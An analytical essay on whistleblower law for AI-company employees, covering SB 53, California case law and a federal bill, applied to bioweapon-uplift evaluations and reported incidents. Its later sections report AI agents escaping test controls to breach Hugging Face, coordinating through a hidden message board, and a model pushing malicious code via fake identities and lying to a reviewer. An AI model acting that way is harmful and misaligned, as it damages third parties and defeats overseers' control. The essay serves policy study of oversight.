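The definition excludes risks from information that people can already find in much the same form outside AI models. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm done in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

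The words "will materially contribute" describe the outcome being risked, and the employee doesn't have to predict that it will happen. A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that a material risk of catastrophe exists, even if she thinks the catastrophe itself is unlikely. In the same way, a doctor can believe there is a material risk that a patient will die in surgery and still expect the patient to live. Kraus lost his British case because he believed only that a breach was possible, but under SB 53 a belief in a possibility can be enough if the possibility is material.

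SB 53 does not define "material". In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a securities case about merger talks, the US Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude. A California court that used this approach could find a 1 percent chance of 5,000 deaths material. *Basic* concerned what investors want to know, so the court would not have to follow it, but the approach suits a statute about rare and very large harms.

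An employer would probably argue that "specific and substantial danger" must add something to "catastrophic risk". It might cite the *Chambers* factors, under which a speculative or improbable harm does not qualify, but those factors come from a federal statute and do not bind California courts. "Specific and substantial" can also add a requirement without raising the required probability. Any material risk of more than 50 deaths is presumably substantial, so the added requirement may come from "specific", which could mean only that the employee must identify a particular model, ability or missing safeguard instead of a general worry about AI.

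### Fifty-one people in one incident

Oddly, under these thresholds a small but material chance of 51 deaths is a catastrophic risk, while a near certainty of 40 is not. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from a research group on AI law, argues that this will discourage whistleblowers because the exact harm from a new kind of risk is extremely difficult to work out. The reasonable cause standard reduces the problem a little. An employee who sensibly estimated 60 deaths should keep her protection even if experts later settled on 30, but she would need some basis for the higher number.

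The single-incident rule could exclude very large harms. LawAI gives the example of a model that threatens hundreds of lives through separate channels and at different times. Or suppose a model acting alone could steal $10 million from each of 200 companies, for a total of $2 billion. SB 53 does not define an incident, so the employer could argue that these are 200 small incidents. The employee would have a stronger case with evidence that the thefts would form one coordinated operation.

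The list of model behaviors excludes other risks. LawAI reads it as not covering a cyberattack or murder that a human directs a model to commit, however many people it harms. That reading may be slightly too strict, because someone who directs a model to attack a target and then leaves it to work for a week has arguably not meaningfully supervised it. If a human approves each step, LawAI is clearly right, and an employee worried about that kind of attack would have to find a violation to report.

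### How California reads "reasonable cause to believe"

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, also uses the phrase "reasonable cause to believe." It protects employees in every industry who report a violation of law to a government agency, someone with authority over them, or a colleague who can investigate. It does not cover reports of dangers that break no law.

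In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), the California Supreme Court considered how certain an employee has to be. Richard Green was an inspector at a company that made parts for military and civilian aircraft. He complained to managers that the company was shipping parts that had failed inspection, and it later dismissed him. He had not gone to a government agency, which section 1102.5 then required, so he sued under the common law for dismissal in violation of public policy, as Grace Pierce had in New Jersey.

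The court let Green's claim go ahead because federal aviation regulations expressed a public policy in favor of safe aircraft. He did not have to prove that his employer had broken the law, only that it dismissed him for reporting his "reasonably based suspicions" of illegal activity. California has since extended section 1102.5 to internal reports, and courts apply much the same test to its "reasonable cause" clause.

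The word "suspicions" sets a fairly low bar, but *Green* helps only an employee who suspects something illegal. In *Love v. Motion Industries* (2004), a federal trial court in California required the employee to point to some statute, rule or regulation that the conduct might have violated. Green could point to the aviation rules. What he reported was also easier to verify than a contested forecast, since an inspection record shows whether a part failed. A court could reasonably apply the same test to SB 53's danger clause and ask whether the employee had a reasonably based suspicion of a material risk. *Green* does not indicate what evidence would support such a suspicion when her colleagues disagree.

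The phrase "reasonable cause to believe," read literally, concerns the employee's grounds more than her state of mind. This reading could help an employee like Pierce, who admitted she did not know whether saccharin was unsafe. An engineer with worrying test results might have reasonable cause to believe there is a danger even if she had not made up her mind. But California courts often describe the test as reasonable belief, so an employee would be unwise to rely on the literal reading.

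A later decision on section 1102.5 should help employees whose managers already know about a problem. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), a nightclub worker had complained to the owner about her unpaid wages. The California Supreme Court held that she had "disclosed" a violation even though the owner already knew of it. SB 53 uses the same verb. If courts read it the same way, a covered employee will not lose protection just because her managers have seen the same test results. In the Ninth Circuit, managers' existing knowledge counted against David Sanders.

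### Who may report a danger

SB 53's danger clause applies only to covered employees, who must be "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident: harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, certain tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and certain cases of a model deceiving the developer.

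LawAI describes a broad and a narrow reading of this definition. The broad reading could cover anyone with some responsibility for information security, because security staff help prevent the theft of model weights. The narrow reading would cover only the safety team, or only its members who work on catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks the wording probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety. An engineer who trains models and notices something alarming may still not know whether the definition covers her until a court decides.

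The California legislature could have avoided this uncertainty. A legislative analysis of an earlier version of the bill describes protection for any "employee" who had reasonable cause to believe that a developer's activities posed a "critical risk". *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed who was eligible.

The usual argument for covering only the narrower group is that its members are the best informed, so their reports should be better. They may also face a stricter test. If a California court followed the reasoning in *Korashi* or *Hall*, it would expect a safety researcher to have read the evaluation results and asked for any documents that were obviously missing before she reported. A court would expect less of the employees with the least access to those documents, but most of them cannot use the danger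 clause.

SB 53 also limits whom a covered employee may tell. The official print from the California Legislature lists the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, and another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include the press or California's Office of Emergency Services, although SB 53 requires that office to set up a way for the public to report critical safety incidents. An employee who tells the office about a danger that breaks no law therefore seems to fall outside the clause.

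Contractors and outside evaluators are not employees, so neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 protects them. Developers often hire contractors for safety evaluations, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full time for one company over a long period might persuade a court that she is an employee. Someone employed by an independent testing organization would have a much harder time making that argument.

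### The anonymous channel and good faith

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to give covered employees a way to report internally and anonymously. The company must update the employee each month on its investigation. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors every quarter, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing.

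To use this channel, an employee only needs to believe "in good faith" that her information indicates a danger of the listed kind or a violation, which is a subjective test. Protection from retaliation still requires reasonable cause, so a sincere employee with weak grounds may use the channel but may have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and fires her. LawAI identifies this as an inconsistency in the act.

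Suppose a researcher sees one strange result, honestly takes it as a sign that a model is escaping control, and reports it anonymously. A colleague would have known that a broken test caused it. The researcher has used the channel as the legislature intended, since a company wants to hear about strange results before anyone knows their cause. But if her manager recognizes her writing and fires her, the company can argue that nobody with her training could have believed the result was real.

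Her lawyer's one remaining argument would be that the internal process is not "reasonable", as the act requires, because it invites good-faith reports but lets the company punish employees for making them. Even if a court agreed that the company had set up a bad channel, it is unclear what she would win. The legislature could have required only good faith throughout, as the federal railroad law does.

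### Reporting a violation of SB 53

A covered employee can avoid many of these difficulties by reporting that the developer has broken SB 53's transparency rules. Other employees can do the same under section 1102.5, which SB 53 expressly preserves for them. The main rules are these:

- A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk.
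- A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it.
- A large frontier developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it releases a new model.
- A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

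Suppose a company's framework promises that outside experts will test every new model for biological risks before release, and the company releases one without the test. An employee can compare the framework with the release date. She does not need an opinion on how likely an attack is, and a colleague's belief that the model is harmless does not rebut her report. Petitt benefited in the same way from the rules on airline safety management. Tamosaitis also did not have to predict an explosion to complain that a testing question was being closed too early.

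This route depends on what the company promised. Developers write their own frameworks, and if a company promises only "appropriate" testing, the employee has to argue about what is appropriate, which may bring back the original disagreement. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. An employee who knows about the change could not reasonably believe that the old promise still applied, much as Hindsman could not rely on a rule after checking it with the regulator. The duty to comply with a framework applies only to large frontier developers. In January 2026 LawAI knew of just one, OpenAI, though that count is now almost a year old.

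The ban on misleading statements exempts anything the company said in good faith, provided it was "reasonable under the circumstances". When qualified people disagree about a model's risk, the company's public claim that the risk is low may therefore be lawful even if it turns out to be wrong. An employee who only disagrees with the claim has a weak basis for reporting a violation. She has a much stronger one if she knows that the company's tests indicated a higher risk and that the executives had seen the results. She would not have to prove what the executives believed, because she needs only reasonable cause to believe that they broke the rule.

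The incident rule is less useful for warnings because three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. Only the clause on deception by a model can apply when nobody has been hurt. SB 53 also defines these incidents twice, and the definitions differ slightly. In the whistleblower part, a theft of model weights counts if it causes injury or loss of property, but in the part that requires companies to report incidents, it counts only if it causes death or injury. An employee relying on the whistleblower definition might complain that her company failed to report a theft that caused only loss of property. She would be wrong about the company's duty, but *Green* suggests that she should keep her protection if her mistake was reasonable.

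### Two lawsuits under the older law

The AI cases that have reached the courts rely on section 1102.5. Devin Kim worked at xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, from April 2024 until September 15, 2025. His lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight filed *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) in a California court in June 2026. It alleges that in January 2025 he warned the company's safety adviser that Grok could provide usable guidance on making bombs or biological weapons. In July he allegedly proposed strengthening tests for biological risk and training Grok to refuse dangerous questions. He also wrote a report on racial discrimination by the model, according to the complaint. His supervisor allegedly told him that "AI safety is useless" and dismissed him in the week he was due to present his work to the company's leaders. No court has tested these allegations.

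SB 53 was not in force when xAI dismissed Kim, so his complaint has to connect his fears to other laws. For the weapons, it cites a federal ban on giving such information to someone the provider knows intends to use it for a violent crime. The complaint alleges that xAI "knew or had reason to know" of such users, a looser standard than the knowledge the ban requires. For discrimination, it cites a section of California's Government Code declaring that nobody "should be discriminated against" in the use of AI systems. That section states a policy and does not obviously prohibit anything. It may be more useful in Kim's separate claim for dismissal in violation of public policy, the kind of claim Green brought.

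If SB 53 had applied, Kim could have reported the weapons danger without identifying a law that xAI was breaking. But the company could have argued that he was not yet a covered employee when he gave his first warning, because he was running research tools in January 2025 and joined the safety team full time only in July.

Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid robot developer Figure AI, sued the company in federal court in California on November 21, 2025. According to DDG's account of the lawsuit, the company dismissed him on September 2, a few days after his most detailed written warnings, which covered the robot's force and the end of work on safety certification. The company cited a "change in direction". It denies the claims and blames poor performance, according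 to the news site AllMind.

DigiconAsia, a technology news site, reports that Gruendel relies partly on federal workplace safety rules, which gives him a firmer legal basis than Kim has for much of the complaint. A robot that could injure a worker may violate those rules even if it could never hurt 50 people. Because of that 50-person threshold, SB 53 would probably have been little use to him, even if Figure AI is a frontier developer. No ruling on whether his belief was reasonable has been reported, so the case offers no guidance yet.

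### The federal bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would cover many of the people SB 53 leaves out. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors at any company, whatever the size of its models. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced it on May 15, 2025, and House members introduced a matching bill.

Under the bill, a person may report conduct that she "reasonably believes" is an "AI violation". That term covers violations of federal law connected with AI and "any failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI "may pose" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill has no minimum number of deaths, no single-incident rule and no list of model behaviors.

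The bill's words "may pose" could matter a good deal for contested risks. SB 53 requires a belief that the developer's activities do pose a danger, although the danger can consist of a risk. Read literally, the bill would protect an employee who reasonably thought that a danger might exist but was not sure. An employer could reply that "may" only shows that the danger lies in the future, and that the possible danger must still be "substantial and specific." Because the bill borrows that phrase from the law on federal employees, judges would probably also consult *Chambers* on how likely the harm must be. The employee's reading fits the words better, but it is hard to say how much difference the wording would make in court.

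A separate clause requires an employee to believe even less when reporting security problems. It protects reports of any lapse that "could potentially allow" someone to steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. An engineer who found an unlocked server could report it under this clause without having to judge whether anyone would steal the model or what they would do with it.

The bill's weakest phrase is "failure to appropriately respond", which *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) recommends that Congress delete. The paper argues that a whistleblower would have to prove both the danger and the inadequacy of the employer's response, and that a company could use any response, however cosmetic, as a defense. This slightly overstates the burden, because the reasonable-belief clause seems to apply to the response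 too. An employee who reasonably believed the response was inadequate would not have to prove that it was.

Timing is a more serious problem. An employee who tells her supervisor about a danger the day after discovering it is not reporting a failure to respond, because the company has not yet had a chance to respond. Read literally, the bill might not protect her first warning, which is the one most likely to be useful. The clause does fit later disputes like Tamosaitis's, in which everyone knows about the problem and the argument is over what to do, but those reports would still be protected if the clause were deleted.

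| Route | Who may use it | What the person must believe |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, danger | Covered employees | With reasonable cause, that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk |
| SB 53, violation | Covered employees | With reasonable cause, that the developer broke the transparency rules |
| SB 53, anonymous channel | Covered employees of large frontier developers | In good faith, that the information indicates such a danger or violation |
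| Section 1102.5 | All employees | With reasonable cause, that someone broke the law, including SB 53 |
| Federal bill | Employees and independent contractors, current or former | Reasonably, that there is a violation of federal law, a failure to respond to a danger, or a security lapse |

Congress had not yet acted on the bill when Gitau and colleagues published their proposals in July 2026. If the bill does not pass before the current session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

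### Proposals for a lower standard

Gitau and colleagues also want the federal bill to cover people who have access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, which would include many outside evaluators. They want it to protect reports of state AI law violations too. Without that protection, an employee who reported a breach of SB 53 to a federal agency would have to show that it was also a federal violation or a danger the company had not addressed.

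Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits SB 53 with recognizing that employees need a secure channel and notice of their rights. LawAI objects to the law's death threshold and points out that New York's whistleblower law can cover significant harm to even one person.

There is a good case for lowering the threshold in the whistleblower part alone. SB 53 uses nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk there and in its transparency rules. A high threshold in the transparency rules limits what a company must plan for and publish. In the whistleblower part, the definition determines which warnings protect an employee from dismissal. Lowering the threshold there would protect an employee who warns of 20 deaths without adding to her employer's paperwork.

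Industry groups opposed SB 53 as a whole. A California Assembly analysis lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents, and TechNet and the state's Chamber of Commerce as opposed unless the bill was amended. Anthropic, an AI developer, supported it. Employers might naturally object that a lower threshold would invite more weak allegations. SB 53 also gives employers the same clear-and-convincing burden of proof as Sarbanes-Oxley, so weak allegations would also hurt some companies that do little wrong. But employees would still need reasonable cause, which already excludes allegations with no basis.

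A good-faith standard would remove that filter, so the objection to it is stronger. An employee could sincerely believe that a chatbot was plotting against her, accuse named colleagues of helping it, and keep her protection. A compromise would be to require only good faith for reports through the internal channel and keep reasonable cause for reports to outsiders. The company would have to tolerate some poor reports, but they would stay inside the company, and SB 53 already instructs employees to make internal reports on the basis of good faith. British law similarly requires more of a worker who goes to an outside body than of one who tells her employer.

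A broader reform would protect any disclosure that an employee reasonably believes would reduce the chance of a catastrophe. She could report a near miss, a skipped check or an understaffed safety team without having to estimate casualties or identify a broken rule. LawAI makes a similar but narrower point about SB 53. It regrets that the law has no protected internal channel for warning of the risk of a critical safety incident, because such warnings could help prevent incidents.

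Nearly any complaint about an AI company could qualify under a broader rule, because an employee could argue that hiring more staff, delaying a product or publishing confidential code would reduce the risk slightly. Employers would also reasonably object that a disclosure can increase the danger it describes, for example by revealing how to defeat a safeguard. SB 53 addresses this problem by exempting covered employees' reports from the state's public records law and requiring officials to consider trade secrets and security before passing them on. A broader rule would need similar limits on who may receive a report. It would probably also have to require that the expected reduction in risk be material, which would bring back some of the uncertainty the rule was meant to remove.

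## Applying the standard to a report of a dangerous capability

SB 53 protects a covered employee who warns that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, if she has reasonable cause to believe the risk is material. Researchers disagree about how much AI models help with this. Applying the test to such a warning still means inferring from older cases.

### How much AI helps novices

The largest public experiment on the question took place in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that stand in for the steps of producing a virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading AI models, without the models' usual filters for dangerous requests. The other 76 could use only the internet.

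Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) finished the three core tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers later pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (success was less likely with AI) to 2.62. Forecasters had expected 27 percent to finish with AI and 12 percent without it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

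The main result supports people who think the danger is small, but the pooled estimate gives others reason to worry. A later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), adds to that worry. Rodriguez and colleagues read the participants' AI conversations and lab notebooks and found that the models often gave wrong advice on a planning step that required no manual skill. Only 29 of the 77 people in the AI group made planning choices that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded at that task. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The 2025 trial is therefore less reassuring about newer models, but only another trial could show how much more they help.

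Models look more capable in tests that involve no laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which an OpenAI model outperformed 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures.

The review also reports that some experts think novices would still struggle to get equipment and materials and to carry out complex procedures, while others think AI already makes weapons development somewhat easier than the internet alone does. Experts also disagree about whether AI mainly helps novices or people who already have the skills. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on attackers' lack of laboratory experience.

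Developers have acted despite this uncertainty. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added safeguards because it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons. In a 2026 system card, which describes a model's tests and risks, Anthropic treated its Mythos 5 model as able to help with known weapons. It judged that the model was below the company's threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

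### A hypothetical evaluator

In a hypothetical case set in late 2026, an evaluator with a doctorate in virology works on the safety team of a large frontier developer in California. She tests a model that the company plans to release the next month. Sixty science students attempt harmless laboratory tasks, half with the model and half with only the internet. Nine of the 30 students with the model finish, compared with four of the other 30.

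If the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that wide in about one trial in five. Her equally qualified colleagues call the result inconclusive. She has also read the students' conversations with the model and seen it give correct advice where older models failed. She thinks there is an even chance that the model gives meaningful help. According to the company's own threat assessment, if the model does give such help, there is a 4 percent chance that it will be used in an attack in the year after release, with about 1,000 deaths. Her overall estimate is therefore a 2 percent chance (0.5 × 0.04) of about 1,000 deaths, or an expected loss of about 20 lives.

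She sends her data and estimate to the head of safety and asks for a delay. The company releases the model on schedule and fires her.

### Sincerity, evidence and training

The evaluator's subjective belief is that the risk is 2 percent. The company might produce a message in which she told a friend that the result "may well be noise", but that is consistent with her thinking there is an even chance that it is noise. The message would hurt her case only if she had told the head of safety that the model was certainly dangerous.

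The colleagues' best argument is the one-in-five figure. Scientists often decline to announce an effect unless chance would produce such a result less than one time in 20. That convention protects the scientific literature from false findings, but SB 53 does not make it the test for reasonable cause, and a result that misses that threshold does not show that the model is harmless. In *Dodd v. Polysar Latex*, the engineer's belief was reasonable although his employer disputed the test results and he was tentative himself. The evaluator's evidence is probably enough for a reasonable person to believe that a risk exists, even though her colleagues could reasonably disagree.

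Her doctorate helps her explain why the students' conversations are worrying, but it also means a court would expect more of her. Under the reasoning in *Korashi*, she should have read all the records she could get. She should also know that small trials mislead and that the 2025 trial found no clear effect. Her report would be easier to attack if it left out the weaknesses of her data.

### A 2 percent chance of 1,000 deaths

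A risk of 1,000 deaths in one attack is well above SB 53's threshold of 50. It is harder to show that the model gives expert-level assistance, which the law also requires, because her trial measured whether students finished, not how expert the advice was. A court could accept that the model helped and still ask for evidence of how expert the help was. Her reading of the conversations supplies some, and tests that compare models with experts would supply more. SB 53 also excludes risks from information that is available in much the same form elsewhere. Her trial is better evidence on this point because her comparison group had the internet.

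Whether a 2 percent risk is "material" depends on how a California court reads the word. A court that followed *Basic v. Levinson* and considered probability and magnitude together would probably find the risk material, but one that looked only at the probability might not. Her report should count as specific because it identifies one model, one ability and a release date.

The *Chambers* factors apply to federal employees, so suppose instead that she tested the model for a federal agency. As with the 2 percent chance of a dam failure, the result would depend on whether the court weighed gravity against likelihood or first required a minimum likelihood. The timing helps her somewhat, since the risk would begin with the release a month later, although an attack might come much later or never. She would be safest leading with the students' results, which she had already observed, as Chambers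 did with the drunk drivers whom officers no longer stopped.

In Britain, the answer depends on what has to be "likely". If the attack must be likely, a 2 percent chance is far below the more-than-even chance that *Kraus* required. If people's exposure to a danger must be likely, the planned release supports her case, but she puts the chance that the model is dangerous at all at only 50 percent, which falls just short.

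She would also have to show that the risk endangers someone. If the attack would hit a city of one million people, an expected 20 deaths gives each resident a 1 in 50,000 chance of dying. A tribunal might find no danger if it considered each resident separately, but it would probably find danger if it considered the whole city. None of the British decisions discussed here settles which approach is right.

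### The developer's reply

The company could answer that the result is inconclusive and that it will run a larger trial after the release. The evaluator would then know why her colleagues are unconvinced, but she would have no new reason to think the model is safe. Unlike Eltzroth, she has not refused any work, so the company's answer would matter mainly if she made a second report without addressing it.

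She could point out that developers have added safeguards because they could not rule out a danger. A company with such a policy would struggle to call her unreasonable for taking the same uncertainty seriously. But being unable to rule out a danger is a lower standard than having reasonable cause to believe that the risk is material, since nobody can rule out every danger. The comparison helps her only because she, like Anthropic, has test results that support her concern.

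She might instead report a violation if the company's framework promised extra safeguards for a model like this one. The wording would matter a good deal. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that can "significantly help" threat actors to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. A result like the evaluator's might support a reasonable belief that a model had crossed a threshold like the old one, but it would be much weaker evidence that a model had crossed one like the new one.

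### Changing one fact at a time

The next table shows how five changes would affect the evaluator's estimate. The figures for the outside expert and the safeguard are assumptions.

| Change | Chance the model gives real help | Chance of an attack if it does | Overall chance | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 4% | 2% | 20 |
| No test results | Unknown | 4% | Unknown | Unknown |
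| A small replication fails | 40% | 4% | 1.6% | 16 |
| A large replication fails | 10% | 4% | 0.4% | 4 |
| An outside expert agrees | 80% | 4% | 3.2% | 32 |
| A safeguard stops nine attacks in ten | 50% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 2 |

Without test results, the evaluator could cite only studies of other models. She would have a stronger case than Crosby, who feared a fault in a program nobody had written, because her model exists. But a court would ask why she had not tested it. If the company had refused to let her, she could report that refusal, which would be a violation if the company had promised a test in the framework.

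A failed replication is weak evidence against an effect if the trial was unlikely to detect one. Suppose the second trial had a 36 percent chance of detecting a real effect, the same chance the 2025 trial had of detecting a doubling of the odds. It would miss a real effect 64 percent of the time and, if there were no effect, would correctly find nothing about 95 percent of the time. A failure would therefore be only about one and a half times as likely if the model were harmless as if the effect were real, and it would lower her estimate from 50 percent to about 40 percent. If the second trial had a 90 percent chance of detecting the effect, a failure would lower her estimate to about 10 percent. Her belief could still be sincere, but she would need to explain why she trusted the smaller trial over the larger one.

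An outside expert's agreement would help the whistleblower, as a government scientist's shared concern probably would have helped Tamosaitis. It would help most if the expert had separate evidence, since someone who reads only the same 60 results may repeat the same mistake. Agreement alone would not be enough under the reasoning in *Lachance v. White*.

The evaluator could also lose her protection by seeking out that expert. SB 53 lists the groups of people she may tell, and an outside scientist qualifies only if he belongs to one of them. If she sent him confidential results, the company could say it dismissed her for the leak. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a similar reason in October 2026 for dismissing three safety employees, who say it punished them for speaking out. The evaluator would do better to ask the company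 to hire an expert.

If she did not know about a safeguard, the reasonableness of her belief depends on whether she could have discovered it. Suppose another team had secretly built a filter that would stop nine attacks in ten. The real risk would be far lower than she thought, but her belief would still be reasonable, much like that of the pipefitter Dwyer, who had no access to the radiation readings. If the release plan described the filter and she never opened the plan, her case would be more like Hall's. Once she knew of the filter, she would need grounds for doubting it, such as evidence that the company did not use it everywhere. The contractor chats that The Next Web described show that such gaps occur.

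### The breach of Hugging Face

The attack the evaluator fears may never happen, but another feared event did in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's models escaped from a test of their ability to find and exploit software flaws. The models were working as agents, taking many steps on their own, in isolated computer environments with some safeguards off. An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release took most of the actions that followed.

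On July 8 agents got around the controls and reached the internet. Between July 11 and July 13 they broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for answers to their test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its role on July 21. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the evaluation group METR and a Redwood Research contractor, also describes OpenAI agents coordinating a hack over several days. Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) reported that the breach was serious but its immediate consequences were limited.

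Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report that two employees had emailed top executives months before the incident, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time.

OpenAI's report adds two later signs. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents left notes for one another, and saw agents reach the internet when they were not supposed to. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

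### How a court might have judged a warning

SB 53's danger clause would probably not have protected an employee who had predicted exactly what happened and nothing worse, because the published accounts describe no deaths and no damage close to $1 billion. She would have needed reasonable cause to believe there was a material risk of something much worse, such as agents breaking into a hospital or a power grid.

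The date of the warning would also have mattered. Early in the year, an employee would have had to predict that agents would try to escape, succeed and then attack someone. After May 26, anyone who knew what the internal team had seen could show that agents had already got past one of the controls. That is closer to the "detailed circumstances" of impending harm that the Federal Circuit looks for, though the step from internet access to mass casualties would still have needed support. The on-call staff's decision on June 27 would not have made it unreasonable to disagree, and it might have helped to show that the company was leaving a known problem alone.

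An employee who had not heard about the May observations might have had trouble relying on them. The test for federal employees includes facts that were "readily ascertainable", but OpenAI says that even the leaders who handled the July 5 response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages. A court might doubt that an ordinary employee could easily have found out more.

The emails about monitoring would fit better as a report of a violation if OpenAI's published framework promised monitoring that the tests lacked. The senders would not have had to predict an escape. The federal bill would offer another argument, because the executives' reported answer could support a reasonable belief that the company had failed to respond appropriately to a danger.

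### Why the breach does not prove the warnings reasonable

A court has to judge a belief by what the employee knew or could easily have learned when she made the report. The breach came afterward, so it could not have been one of her reasons. An employee who predicted the breach because of a dream would have been right without having reasonable grounds.

Still, a warning that comes true is more likely to have had good grounds than one that does not. Suppose 1,000 employees each warn that a model will escape. Two hundred have good evidence, and in their cases the chance of an escape is 30 percent. The other 800 are guessing, and the chance is 3 percent. Escapes then follow 60 of the well-founded warnings and 24 of the guesses. If all we know about a warning is that it came true, the chance that it was well founded is 71 percent, up from 20 percent before we knew the outcome.

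A court can get better evidence than the outcome by reading the employee's emails and the test records and asking her what she knew. Once it has done so, the model's escape adds very little evidence about whether her belief was reasonable. If the court relied on outcomes, it would protect 24 people who had guessed and reject 140 who had good evidence but whose models happened not to escape.

Evidence that investigators find after an event can still be useful when it concerns the period before the report. OpenAI's dated record of the agents' activity in May could confirm an employee's account of what she saw that month. The company also wrote that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A lawyer for the employee could use that sentence to show that the signals existed, but would still have to prove that the employee knew about them.

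Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that, since the breach, Anthropic and Meta have said that their own models hacked real systems during testing. An employee who now warns that a model might escape from a test can cite the breach and these incidents as evidence, but she would still need to explain why her own company's controls might fail.

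## Applying the standard to a report that a model deceives its developer

A company can test whether a model helps novices with laboratory work by giving it to novices and counting how many succeed. Testing whether a model deceives its developer is harder, because the test has to establish what the model will do when it gets the chance, not just what it can do. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls this "a significantly harder scientific problem". SB 53 nevertheless counts certain deception of a developer as a critical safety incident, so an employee may have to decide whether she has seen such deception.

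### One false statement, several explanations

Suppose a model working for its developer reports that it has run a safety check, but the logs show that it has not. The same false report could have several causes. The model may have a goal that the check would have obstructed. Its training may have rewarded reports that looked complete, so it now writes them whether or not it has done the work. It may be playing a part because its instructions resembled a story about a scheming machine. Or it may have recognized the job as a test and stopped treating the consequences as real.

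The dangers differ, however, because more training might correct a habit of overstating finished work, while a model that hides things to protect a goal might also hide that the training had failed. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't settle much, because its honesty is in doubt. Developers can read its chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it acts, but those notes may also be inaccurate.

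Test results can mislead in either direction, because a model may behave worse than it would in real life if it takes the scenario for fiction, and better if it suspects that its honesty is being tested. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. She adds that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the tests.

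### The July 2026 test of Mythos 5

AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which AI agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. Researchers ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. To measure the models' full hacking ability, they allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behavior. On July 28, 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic, and the institute stopped the tests within an hour.

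In ten of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organizations outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When a reviewer objected, the model called the problem an "honest mistake" and tried to add the code again, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

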